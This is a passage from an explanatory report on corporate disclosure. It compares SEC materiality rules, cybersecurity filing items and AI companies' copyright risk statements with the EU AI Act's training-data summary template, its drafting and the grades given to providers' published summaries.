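Staff bulletins are guidance without the Commission's official approval, but a federal appeals court found this one persuasive a year later, in *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities*. Managers have also used the bulletin's reasoning to defend large errors, arguing that if a small percentage does not prove an error harmless, a large one does not prove that it matters. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, examined letters between companies and the SEC about accounting errors. In most cases, managers judged the error immaterial although it exceeded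 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in several periods. They usually acknowledged the size of the error openly and also offered other benchmarks. The sample includes only errors that came up in correspondence with the SEC, so it may not show how companies treat errors in general.

The SEC applies the materiality standard to individual documents largely through comment letters. Its staff review a company's report and ask why the company left something out or what a phrase means. The company replies, and often agrees to disclose more in future reports. The SEC later publishes the letters and replies, so lawyers for other companies can learn what the staff objected to. The AI Office's compliance dialogues with model providers are similar, but they may never be made public.

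### Silence and half-truths

Investors themselves can also sue companies. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids a company to make an untrue statement of a material fact, or to omit a material fact needed to keep its statements from misleading. In Basic v. Levinson, the U.S. Supreme Court made class actions under the rule much easier. People who trade on a large public market rely on a price that reflects what the company has said, so courts may presume that they relied on a false statement without proof that each one read it. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its statement never affected the price.

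The justices added in a footnote that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose, so Basic could have answered the rumours with "no comment". That left the harder question of whether silence is misleading when an item of Regulation S-K requires a company to disclose something.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether leaving required information out of a company's reports could be securities fraud. A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a high-sulphur fuel oil that a coming international shipping rule would largely push out of use. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its reports. In February 2018 it announced that customers were storing less, partly because the market for this oil was shrinking, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that the SEC's Item 303 had required Macquarie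 to disclose the trend, and that leaving it out was fraud.

The justices unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even when a disclosure item requires the information. The investor has to point to a company statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who never mentions having eaten a whole cake with one who tells a half-truth by saying to his parents that he had dessert. The SEC can still punish a company for the omission, and people who buy shares in a public offering have a separate right to sue if the offering document omits something the rules required.

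For ordinary reports, the ruling means that a duty to cover a subject depends mostly on the SEC's willingness to enforce it. It also gives companies a reason to write less, or more vaguely, because a plaintiff can later call any specific sentence a half-truth.

### Cyberattacks: two items and a deadline

The SEC's treatment of cyberattacks shows how the agency moves from the general standard of materiality towards a rule. In 2011 and 2018, it issued guidance explaining how existing duties applied to cyberattacks. According to NIRI's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance*, the Commission concluded that "under-disclosure regarding cybersecurity persists" despite the guidance.

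The SEC (2023) adopted rules to "enhance and standardize" cybersecurity disclosures. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires each company to describe annually how it assesses and manages cybersecurity risks and who oversees the work. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for sudden events, requires companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. Larger companies had to comply with Item 1.05 from 18 December 2023 and smaller ones from June 2024, according to Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance* (2023).

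The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the attack. It has to decide "without unreasonable delay". Kelley Drye's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosures* (2023) explains that the SEC's first draft asked for a decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", and that the agency softened this to give companies time to evaluate an attack properly. The deadline is a detailed rule, but whether it applies and when it starts depend on the broad standard of materiality. The U.S. Attorney General can also delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety.

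The first 11 companies to report cyberattacks under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K filed quickly, on average 5.45 business days after detecting the attack, and nine of them identified no material impact, according to an analysis by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton cited in Morrison's *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (2024). They were probably filing to be safe. After the head of the SEC division that reviews filings issued a statement on the subject in May 2024, companies began to report lesser incidents under Item 8.01, which is voluntary. Meanwhile, SEC staff wrote to several companies to press for more detail about material effects, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025).

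ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker 2026* (2026), citing Debevoise's updated count, reports that 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05 and 50 under the voluntary item by 21 May 2026. Most of the incidents reported voluntarily never turned out to be material. These numbers are small for two and a half years and several thousand listed companies, partly because the test covers only what matters to investors. The theft of 100,000 people's medical records does serious harm, but it may cost a very large company too little to matter to its shareholders.

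Enforcement has also been thin. In the main group of settlements, in October 2024, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast together paid about $7 million over how they had described the effects of an earlier hack. The SEC found that Unisys had presented cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew intruders had already been in its systems. The agency's best-known case, against the software maker SolarWinds, was dismissed in November 2025, according to Vaquill AI's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Enforcement Update* (2026).

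Five banking and securities associations want the SEC to repeal Items 1.05 and 106. Their May 2025 petition opposed Item 1.05 (DLA Piper, *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules*, 2025), and their April 2026 letter opposed both (Free Writings & Perspectives, 2026). They object that a company must disclose an attack while it is still fighting it, which can alert the attacker, and that an incomplete early report invites lawsuits. Both items were still in force in mid-2026, and companies still had to choose between the mandatory and the voluntary heading.

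### Longer reports, more boilerplate

The associations also argue that companies' disclosures under Item 106 have converged on boilerplate that fulfils the duty but tells investors little about the particular company. The associations want the item removed, so they are not a neutral source, but their claim fits what researchers have found in annual reports as a whole.

*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analyzes the text of American companies' annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The median length roughly doubled, from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The reports also came to contain more boilerplate, more text carried over from the previous year and more internal repetition. They became less specific and harder to read, and hard facts such as numbers made up a smaller share of the text.

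The three researchers then used a statistical method that sorts text into topics by finding words that often occur together. Of 150 topics, three accounted for nearly all of the growth: fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors. New requirements from the SEC and the body that sets accounting standards explained most of the increase. The study cannot show that investors were worse off, since a 50,000-word report may still contain more useful facts than a short one. But it suggests that adding a disclosure item reliably produces more text without a proportional increase in detail that investors could use.

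Item 106 seems especially prone to boilerplate. Every company must answer the same question every year, the honest answer changes little from year to year, and a very specific answer would help attackers, so a company's safest course is to write what its competitors wrote.

Defenders of case-by-case materiality argue for relying less on lists, because a list covers what its drafters thought of, while the question of what a reasonable investor would consider important applies to anything that comes up. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that John White, a former head of the SEC's filings division, said at a 2024 meeting of an SEC advisory committee that the 1976 and 1988 definitions had "stood the test of time".

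The SEC's present leadership agrees. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the public in January 2026 how to revise Regulation S-K, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). JD Supra's *Words and Actions* quotes his complaint about an "avalanche of immaterial information", which is nearly the justices' phrase from 1976. In May the agency proposed rescinding its 2024 climate disclosure rules, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *SEC proposes rolling back controversial Biden climate disclosure rules* quotes its objection that they were "inconsistent with a registrant-specific, materiality-based approach". In November, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed making the rules on executive pay "more principles-based".

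The argument is good as far as the law goes. The Supreme Court's 1976 test covers ransomware without amendment, whereas the FDA needed years to revise the meaning of "healthy". The argument is weaker as an account of what companies do, because a standard can apply to a new problem immediately and still produce almost no documentation until someone enforces it. Between 2011 and 2023, companies had an adaptable test and two rounds of guidance on cyberattacks, and the SEC still concluded that they disclosed too little.

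### What AI companies tell investors

Regulation S-K has no item devoted to AI, so companies have to work out from their general disclosure duties what to say about it. The SEC's first cases concerned firms accused of exaggerating their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. Delphia had told clients that it fed their personal data into its models, but it had not done so.

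In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but people were still helping with most of them. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's poor finances and its cooperation. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought fraud charges against the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. He had told investors that AI completed the purchases, but contract workers were making them by hand.

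These cases were fairly easy because the company had made a statement that could be checked against the facts. The risks that AI creates for large companies are harder, and the copyright suits over training data show how companies handle them. An American court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so damages in a suit covering 500,000 books could be anywhere from $375 million to $75 billion. For a company that earns $100 billion a year, that is between 0.4% and 75% of earnings, before anyone has estimated the chance of losing. Weighing probability against magnitude gives no usable number, so companies describe the risk in words.

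The wording became firmer in October 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic tell investors the AI copyright claims are* (2026), an item from PayAuthors, a news service for authors who may have claims against AI companies.

| Company and date of filing | How it describes the copyright risk |
|---|---|
| Meta, 22 October | Damages per work could be substantial |
| Anthropic, 26 October | Records a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, and reports new suits and demands from other rights holders |
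| Microsoft, 28 October | Lists current claims, and may have to pay damages or buy licences |
| Alphabet, 29 October | Google is "and will continue to be" subject to claims over AI training |

In its previous annual report, Alphabet had warned only that Google "may be" subject to such claims. It had good reason to drop the "may", because in 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a suit against Alphabet partly because it had kept describing privacy failures as a mere possibility after finding one in its social network, Google+. Presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened is a half-truth, and the *Macquarie* ruling still allows private suits over half-truths. Alphabet still named no case and set aside no money for these claims. Microsoft also disclosed that it has limited visibility into the training data of models it gets from other companies, which a fixed list of required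 disclosures probably would not have included.

Anthropic's filing is the most specific of the four about money. Unlike the others, it is the registration statement for a company's first sale of shares to the public, so buyers can sue over a required fact that it omits. It is much less specific about training data, listing the sources as public internet data, licensed data, synthetic data and scanned books. It names no pirate library, although in the lawsuit that led to the settlement Anthropic gave dates in 2021 and 2022 for its downloads from two of them. For an investor who already knows about the $1.5 billion settlement, the libraries' names may add little to the total mix of information. An author checking whether Anthropic copied her book needs those names, but her need counts toward materiality only if she also owns shares.

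## "Sufficiently detailed": how the EU's training-data template was made

EU legislators required a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training data partly for people like the author who wants to know which pirate libraries Anthropic used. The phrase is about as open as "material", but instead of leaving its meaning to judges, legislators had the European Commission turn it into a six-page form. The Commission published the form on 24 July 2025, after a year of consultation and drafting and nine days before providers had to start using it.

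### What the legislators settled

In *Sufficiently detailed?*, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) trace the duty to amendments by the European Parliament, which was responding to concerns from organisations of authors and other rightsholders. The three wrote for Open Future, a European group that campaigns on digital openness, and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. EU copyright law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholders have not opted out. Rightsholders cannot check either condition without knowing what a company copied.

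Article 53(1)(d) contains little more than the phrase "sufficiently detailed" and an instruction to follow the AI Office's template. Most of the guidance is in Recital 107. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its aims. They create no duties, but officials and judges use them to interpret vague wording. According to Recital 107, the training-data summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights, while taking trade secrets into account. A provider could do this by listing its main data collections and explaining its other sources in prose. The template should be simple and effective and allow narrative answers.

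The legislators wanted the summary to be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A provider therefore has to mention every kind of source but doesn't have to describe any in detail. This fits awkwardly with the summary's purpose of helping copyright holders enforce their rights, because copyright protects individual works, and a list of the main data collections probably won't include the one domain name a photographer is looking for.

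### Two earlier drafts

Warso and colleagues published a blueprint for the template in June 2024, some weeks before the AI Office opened its consultation. They chose fields to serve not only copyright holders but also people whose personal data may be in the training set, researchers, victims of discrimination, smaller competitors and consumers. Researchers who study bias would learn how a provider filtered its data, including the cut-off points for what it kept. Competitors would learn whether a licence was exclusive, because large companies could otherwise secure preferential deals unnoticed.

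The AI Office's consultation on general-purpose models ran from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and drew more than 430 responses. The European AI Office (2025) summarised the disagreement in slides for a working group on 17 January. Companies warned that detailed disclosure could create security weaknesses or make them lose their competitive advantage, and they wanted a broad reading of "trade secret". They opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, the proportions of their data mix, and their data-processing methods. Rightsholders and campaign groups wanted a list of every work and argued that trade secrets should not prevent the disclosure of essential information.

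The AI Office's slides also contained its own proposal, with the motto "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". Members of the working group had two weeks to respond, in at most 500 words. The law firm Slaughter and May expected lobbying from both sides and predicted that the real test would be how the leading providers filled in the template and how strictly the AI Office enforced it. The Commission received comments from 111 stakeholders and discussed a draft with members of the European Parliament and a subgroup of the AI Board, which represents the member states. It had planned to adopt the template by the end of June but finished a few weeks late.

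The table compares the three versions. A modality is a kind of content, such as text, images, audio or video.

| Subject | Warso and colleagues, June 2024 | European AI Office, January 2025 | European Commission, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Total size, and each dataset's share of it | Total per modality, overall and for each type of source | One of three ranges per modality, for all sources together |
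| Public datasets to name | All | Those above 5% of the data in this category | Those above 3% of the public data in their modality |
| Licensed data | The source, and whether the licence is exclusive | Size per modality | Whether there is any, and its modality |
| Other private datasets | The source and the owner | Those above 5% of the category | Only those already publicly known |
| Scraped domains | Top 5% or 100,000 for each modality, with weights | Top 10% for each modality | Top 10%, "in a representative manner across all modalities" |
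| Relief for small firms | None | Top 5% or 1,000 domains, except for models with systemic risk | Top 5% or 1,000 domains |
| Filtering | Methods and cut-off points | What the provider considers unwanted, and how it removes it | General description of measures against illegal content |

Most of the changes after January reduced what a company has to publish. The final template dropped the figures for each type of source, so a reader can no longer tell whether user data made up 1% of the training set or 60%. Small firms that build a model with systemic risk can now publish a shorter domain list. The AI Office had also planned to ask how providers find and remove opted-out works after collecting them, but the final question covers measures taken before and during collection. The threshold for naming public datasets, however, fell from 5% to 3%, so companies have to name more of them.

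The proportions disappeared after companies objected to publishing them, but outsiders cannot tell whether the objections were the reason. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a method for grading completed summaries but struggled to determine the ideal answer to each field. They attribute this to not knowing why the Commission chose some fields and left out others, since it finished the template in private. Gahntz had a stake in the outcome because he helped write the 2024 blueprint, but a provider that wants to answer in good faith faces the same difficulty.

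### From purpose to detail

The explanatory notice that accompanies the template gives the Commission's reasoning in general terms. The European Commission lists five purposes for the summary:

- to help rightsholders protect their intellectual property,
- to help people use their data protection rights, and perhaps their rights as consumers,
- to let businesses that build on a model judge how diverse its data is,
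- to let researchers study a model's limits and risks, and
- to make markets more open, for instance by revealing which models a provider used to train its own.

The Commission used these purposes to decide how much detail to require. The template asks for specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully, and leaves out commercially sensitive facts about where the data came from and how the provider curated it. The Commission made this decision separately for each type of source, so the level of detail varies a good deal within a single summary.

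Licensed data needs the least detail, because rightsholders already know about the contracts they signed. A provider only has to tick "yes" and the modality. This reasoning holds for a publisher, but it holds less well for a freelance journalist whose publisher licensed its whole archive without telling her, and it doesn't hold at all for the smaller competitor in the blueprint.

The Commission required more detail about public datasets, such as collections anyone can download from an online repository, because it saw little to keep secret. Providers must name and link to the large ones and explain in general terms how they chose the parts they used. They describe the smaller datasets together.

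Private datasets from data brokers and other third parties are the hardest case to reconcile with the Commission's test. The people whose works are in them may have signed nothing and cannot look inside, so they need the information more than licensors do. Yet the Commission clearly gave trade secrets more weight than that need, since a provider has to name such a dataset only if its existence is already public. Otherwise the provider describes the content in general terms, for example as English-language text that includes copyright-protected works.

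The template requires the most detail about data scraped from the web, because website owners have no contract with the provider and cannot download the resulting dataset. The provider must name its crawlers, explain their purpose and whether they respected paywalls and opt-out signals, give the period of collection, describe the kinds of site they visited, and list the most important domains. It does not have to list individual works, because the Commission considered that this would go beyond the "summary" required by the Act.

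For user data, the provider only has to answer "yes" or "no" on whether it used conversations with its AI models, do the same for data from its other products, and describe those products in general terms. Data protection law already requires companies to inform users separately. For synthetic data generated by another AI model, the provider names that model if it is on the market. If the model is the provider's own and unreleased, the provider must describe that model's training data, as far as it knows it and readers need it. Without this requirement, a company could train a private model on scraped books, train a public model on the private one's output, and report only synthetic data.

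The last field covers all other data, including books the provider scanned itself and answers it paid people to write. The provider only needs to describe this data in prose.

### Filling in the form

The template has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives an overview of the data, the second describes the sources, and the third covers opt-outs and illegal content. The template applies to data from all stages of training, including the later fine-tuning that shapes a model's behaviour. It does not apply to text that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from it.

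Suppose the mid-sized provider in the earlier example used 12 trillion tokens in total. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit.

| Data | Amount | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 12 trillion tokens | A tick beside "more than 10 trillion", the types of content, the languages and the latest collection date |
| Public datasets | 8 trillion | Names and links for those above 240 billion tokens, and a general description of the rest |
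| Its own crawl | 3 trillion, from 3 million domains | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site and a list of domains |
| News archives | 0.6 trillion | "Yes" to licensed data, and "text" |
| Output of the older model | 0.4 trillion | The older model's name and a link to its summary |

The template settles most of the questions that "sufficiently detailed" left open. The provider does not have to name the publishers that licensed their archives, so contracts that forbid naming them do not conflict with the template. The provider may also leave out the amounts in the second column, except the total, which it reports as a range.

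A public dataset is "large" if it exceeds 3% of all the public data in its modality. For a provider that used 8 trillion tokens of public data in a modality, the threshold is 240 billion tokens. If that data consisted of datasets of 5 trillion, 2 trillion, 300 billion and 230 billion tokens and many smaller ones, the provider would name the first three and describe the others. If it added another public dataset of 4 trillion tokens, the threshold would rise to 360 billion and it would no longer have to name the dataset of 300 billion, though it used as much of that dataset as before. No provider has to name more than 33 public datasets per modality, because 34 datasets above 3% would add up to more than 100%.

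A pirate library that anyone can download in bulk would appear to count as a public dataset, since the definition covers collections that are free to download, even if the works are still under copyright. At about 100,000 tokens a book, 500,000 pirated books come to 50 billion tokens, roughly a fifth of the 240 billion at which the provider would have to name the library. A writer whose book was in the library would read only that the smaller public datasets included some copyright-protected books, if the provider chose to mention it.

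The total amount of training data is even less informative, because providers report it only as a range. The ranges for text are below 1 billion tokens, from 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and a provider with 12 trillion tokens ticks the same box as one with 60 trillion. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. Two programs can also split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a provider near 10 trillion may be able to choose its box by choosing how it counts. The template lets providers explain how they counted but does not require them to.

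A firm's size matters most for the list of domains. A large firm that scraped 3 million domains lists the top 10%, or 300,000. A small or medium-sized firm lists the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower, so for the same 3 million domains it lists 1,000 instead of 150,000. The 1,000-domain cap applies to any such firm that scraped more than 20,000 domains, and training a model on web text nearly always involves more than that. A photographer's site that ranked 50,000th would appear on the large firm's list but not the smaller firm's, even if both had copied every picture.

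### Ten per cent of what?

All of this assumes that "top 10%" means a tenth of the domains. The template ranks domains by how much content came from each and asks for the top 10%, which a provider could also read as the largest domains that together account for a tenth of the scraped content.

The two readings give very different lists, because a few sites supply a large share of most crawls. Suppose the second-largest of the 3 million domains supplied half as much text as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. The top *k* domains would then supply a share of *H*(*k*)/*H*(3,000,000), where *H*(*k*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, or approximately ln *k* + 0.577 when *k* is large.

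| List | Number of domains | Share of the scraped text |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of domains | 300,000 | 85% |
| Small firm's limit | 1,000 | 48% |
| Domains that supply the first 10% of text | 3 | 12% |

Real crawls are probably less concentrated in the largest sites than this, so the last list would be longer and the others would cover a smaller share, but the gap would still be very large. A provider that listed three well-known websites would have told people almost nothing about its training data.

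The wording favours counting domains, because the percentage applies to "all domain names" and the size of the content only determines their order. The rule for small firms takes the lower of 5% and 1,000 names, which makes sense if both are numbers of domains. If the 5% were a share of the text, the small firm in the example would reach it with its first domain, and the limit of 1,000 would serve no purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes the list as the top 10% of all domains that a provider has scraped. Neither that page nor the notice binds a court, but a provider that chose the shorter list would be relying on a weak argument.

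Ranking domains across modalities is harder. In January the AI Office wanted a separate list for each modality. The final wording requires one list that covers all modalities "in a representative manner", and Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) objects that a provider could merge everything into one ranking, in which text-heavy sites would displace the sources of images and video. If the ranking uses file size, image sites could displace text sites instead. A news site with 100,000 articles of 500 words holds about 300 megabytes of text, while a photography site with 10,000 pictures of 2 megabytes holds 20 gigabytes, so the photography site ranks far higher by size even though it has fewer items. "Representative" must rule out a list with no image sites from a provider that scraped millions of images. Beyond that, the Commission has left providers to choose the measure,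 and separate lists remain the safest course.

Providers count domains at the level of "example.com", so if the photographer keeps her portfolio on a subdomain of a large hosting service, only the service's name can appear on the list. The list also covers only what the provider, or someone acting for it, scraped. Many developers use Common Crawl as well, a free public archive of web pages that counts as a public dataset under the template. A provider that took the same 3 million domains from Common Crawl would give the archive's name and a link, without having to list any domains. The photographer could look for her site in the archive, but could not tell whether the provider had filtered it out.

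For domains missing from the list, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether their site was scraped and used. The photographer could then find out about her own site, and the provider would not have to publish the other 2.7 million domain names.

### Updates, modified models and older models

A provider must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a "materially significant" change. The Commission did not define that phrase, so the detailed rule still contains a broad standard. Starting to train on users' conversations would probably require an earlier update, while adding a few more months of data from the same news sites presumably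 would not.

Several models can share a summary if its content would be identical for each. A company that modifies another company's model heavily enough to become a provider must name the original model in its summary, but covers only the data it added. The same goes for a provider that fine-tunes its own model into several versions. This spares companies from documenting data they never saw, but a reader may have to consult several summaries to learn what went into a product, and some may not be available yet.

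Older models do not need a summary until August 2027. Their providers may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to find, as long as they state and justify the gaps. A developer that kept poor records can therefore publish less than one that kept good ones, though only for older models. Open Future suspects that companies will present new releases as updates of old models to keep the later deadline, and the notice leaves unclear when an update counts as a new model.

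### Too thin, or detailed enough

Open Future says the blueprint it wrote with Mozilla influenced the template's list of purposes, its coverage of every stage of training and its division of sources by type. It complains that the Commission accepted this framework but then "watered down" the detail. The Commission's position on the exact amount of data is easier to defend than Open Future allows, because no copyright holder needs to know whether a model trained on 12 or 60 trillion tokens to enforce a right. The case for disclosing the proportions of the data mix is stronger, since they would show researchers how far a model depended on, say, social media posts, but they are also what competitors would most like to copy.

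The objection about filtering is stronger. Open Future predicts that a company could comply with the requirement to describe its handling of illegal content by writing "We implemented appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms." The Commission deliberately asked for only a general description, to protect internal business practices, and excluded choices that providers make to improve a model's abilities. The resulting item is open-ended, much like the SEC's annual item on cybersecurity, and companies have similar reasons to answer it with boilerplate.

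On domains, the template compares better with the blueprint than the word "watered" suggests. For text from 3 million domains, the blueprint would have produced a list of 100,000 or 150,000 names, each with its weight. The template requires a large firm to list 300,000, without weights. Only small firms disclose much less.

Journalists reacted more sharply. The European Federation of Journalists' *AI* quotes Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' union DJV, who accused the Commission of giving authors "stones instead of bread". On 30 July 2025, a coalition of creators' organisations that includes the federation called the result a betrayal of the Act's objectives. The federation objects that companies need to reveal only the top 10% of domains and can escape their duties by invoking trade secrets. The second point is not quite right, since the Commission weighed trade secrets when it chose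 the fields, and a provider cannot withhold its domain list as confidential. The federation is right that many of its members will not find their own work in a summary, even if the provider fills it in perfectly.

The Commission responds that the summary was never meant to prove infringement. The AI Office checks whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but under Recital 108 it should not check individual works. Scottish Legal News' *The EU’s AI training data template* points out that rightsholders must still prove in court that a company used their content. The list helps with that proof if a publisher's domain appears near the top, but a domain's absence doesn't show whether the company used it, because the list omits the remaining 90% of domains.

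Companies kept most of what they had asked for in 2024, since the template doesn't require them to list individual works, web addresses of single pages or percentages. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, still noted that preparing a summary takes money and staff, and warned that nobody should misuse the template "to ask for overly detailed information". As long as the Commission treats a correctly completed template as a "sufficiently detailed" summary, a rightsholder who wants more has to persuade the Commission to change the form, or a court to hold that the form falls short of the Act. The Commission calls the template's contents a "common minimal baseline", which leaves some room for the argument in court.

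Blankvoort and colleagues, who graded the summaries, found that free-text fields made them hard to compare and that providers answered in different ways despite the common template. They want more structure or clearer guidance on how to answer. The Commission could not replace all the free text with tick-boxes, because Recital 107 asks for a template that allows a narrative summary. It could still specify the unit for ranking domains, or require a separate list for each modality, without asking providers to reveal anything about their methods.

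In March 2026 the European Parliament sided with rightsholders in a resolution that passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, 2026). The resolution, which does not bind the Commission, recommended improving the template and updating it regularly. It also took the view that information about which third-party content a company used is not in itself a trade secret, which would remove the main reason for several of the thinner fields. One of its proposals would avoid that dispute. Providers would give detailed documentation of their sources to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office, which could tell rightsholders whether a company had used their work. Like the Commission's voluntary answers on request, this would give a rightsholder the detail they need without publishing it to everyone.

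In reply, the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) defended the template as "a clear and uniform framework". The Commission promised to review it where necessary and to explore "complementary mechanisms" for rightsholders, but announced no revision. The notice had provided for a possible review before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but the Commission published no new version by then, and its publication page offers only the version of 24 July 2025. On 24 August, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

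## What AI companies disclosed under the EU template

The AI Office sent its first formal requests a year after the duty to publish a training-data summary began. The largest developers seem to have published no summaries for at least the first five months of that year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported in December 2025 that the developers of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 had included only brief passages about training data in their model cards, the documents that describe a model at release.

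In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for completed summaries to grade, using search engines and AI search tools and manually checking model pages, legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. Elsewhere they found four summaries and a Microsoft file with a similar layout.

### Five documents in January 2026

The researchers split the template into 242 questions, which they call metrics. One is whether the provider gave contact details, and another is whether those details go beyond a general postal address. Each question belongs to one of six dimensions. Four of these (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) make up a transparency score, and the other two (accessibility and comprehension) make up a usefulness score.

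A grader scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives the date of the last update a weight of 1 and each question about the list of crawled domains a weight of 25. The lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit did the grading. Questions that do not apply are excluded, so a developer that ran no crawler loses no points for having no domain list.

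| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The Swiss developers filled in every field, marking those that did not apply. Hugging Face put some information about synthetic data in the wrong field and published its summary as an interactive page that was hard to save. SpeakLeash, a Polish open project, lost points for sending readers to separate papers for details of its public datasets.

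Microsoft's file was much worse and received the lowest grade in the study. In the field on whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the section on user data. But the file may not have been meant as the summary the AI Act requires. Microsoft titled it "Data Summary" and did not mention the Act in it. Phi-4 also dates from December 2024, so Microsoft probably had until August 2027 to publish the required summary.

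Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) later argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article for Tech Policy Press, that if small teams could manage this, well-funded labs could too. That is true of the paperwork, but the small teams also had less to hide. Kieran Maynard, who compiles the summaries into a public dataset, found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 reported no crawler of their own, no commercial licences and no user data. A developer that trains only on public datasets can name them without annoying a licensor or helping a competitor. Bria got high marks for a similar reason, since it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information.

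### From five to eighty

The number of summaries rose quickly as enforcement approached. The first version of Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July 2026, more than six months after the model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic both dated summaries 23 July, ten days before the Commission gained the power to fine them. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and another 46 as missing.

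By those figures, 66% of models had a summary in August and 63% in December, so providers were publishing about as fast as the lab was adding models to its list. Neither figure reliably measures compliance. Twelve of the 16 summaries still waiting for a grade in December are Microsoft's, and several of these cover models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023 and do not need a summary until August 2027. The list of missing summaries also includes no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, two Chinese developers whose summaries the lab could not find in August. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent had published summaries by December.

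The table gives the lab's grades for six leading developers, followed by five smaller or open ones. A C+ means a score of at least 60%, a C at least 50% and a D+ at least 40%.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed as missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
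| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C and C+ | C | 0 |
| Pleias | 2 | A and A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ and A | A+ | 0 |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ and A+ | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| SpeakLeash | 1 | B+ | C+ | 0 |

Some commercial developers did better than the six at the top. Aleph Alpha, a German company, received an A+ for transparency. Adobe received a B+ for the usefulness of its summary for Firefly, its image generator, which is higher than any grade that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic received.

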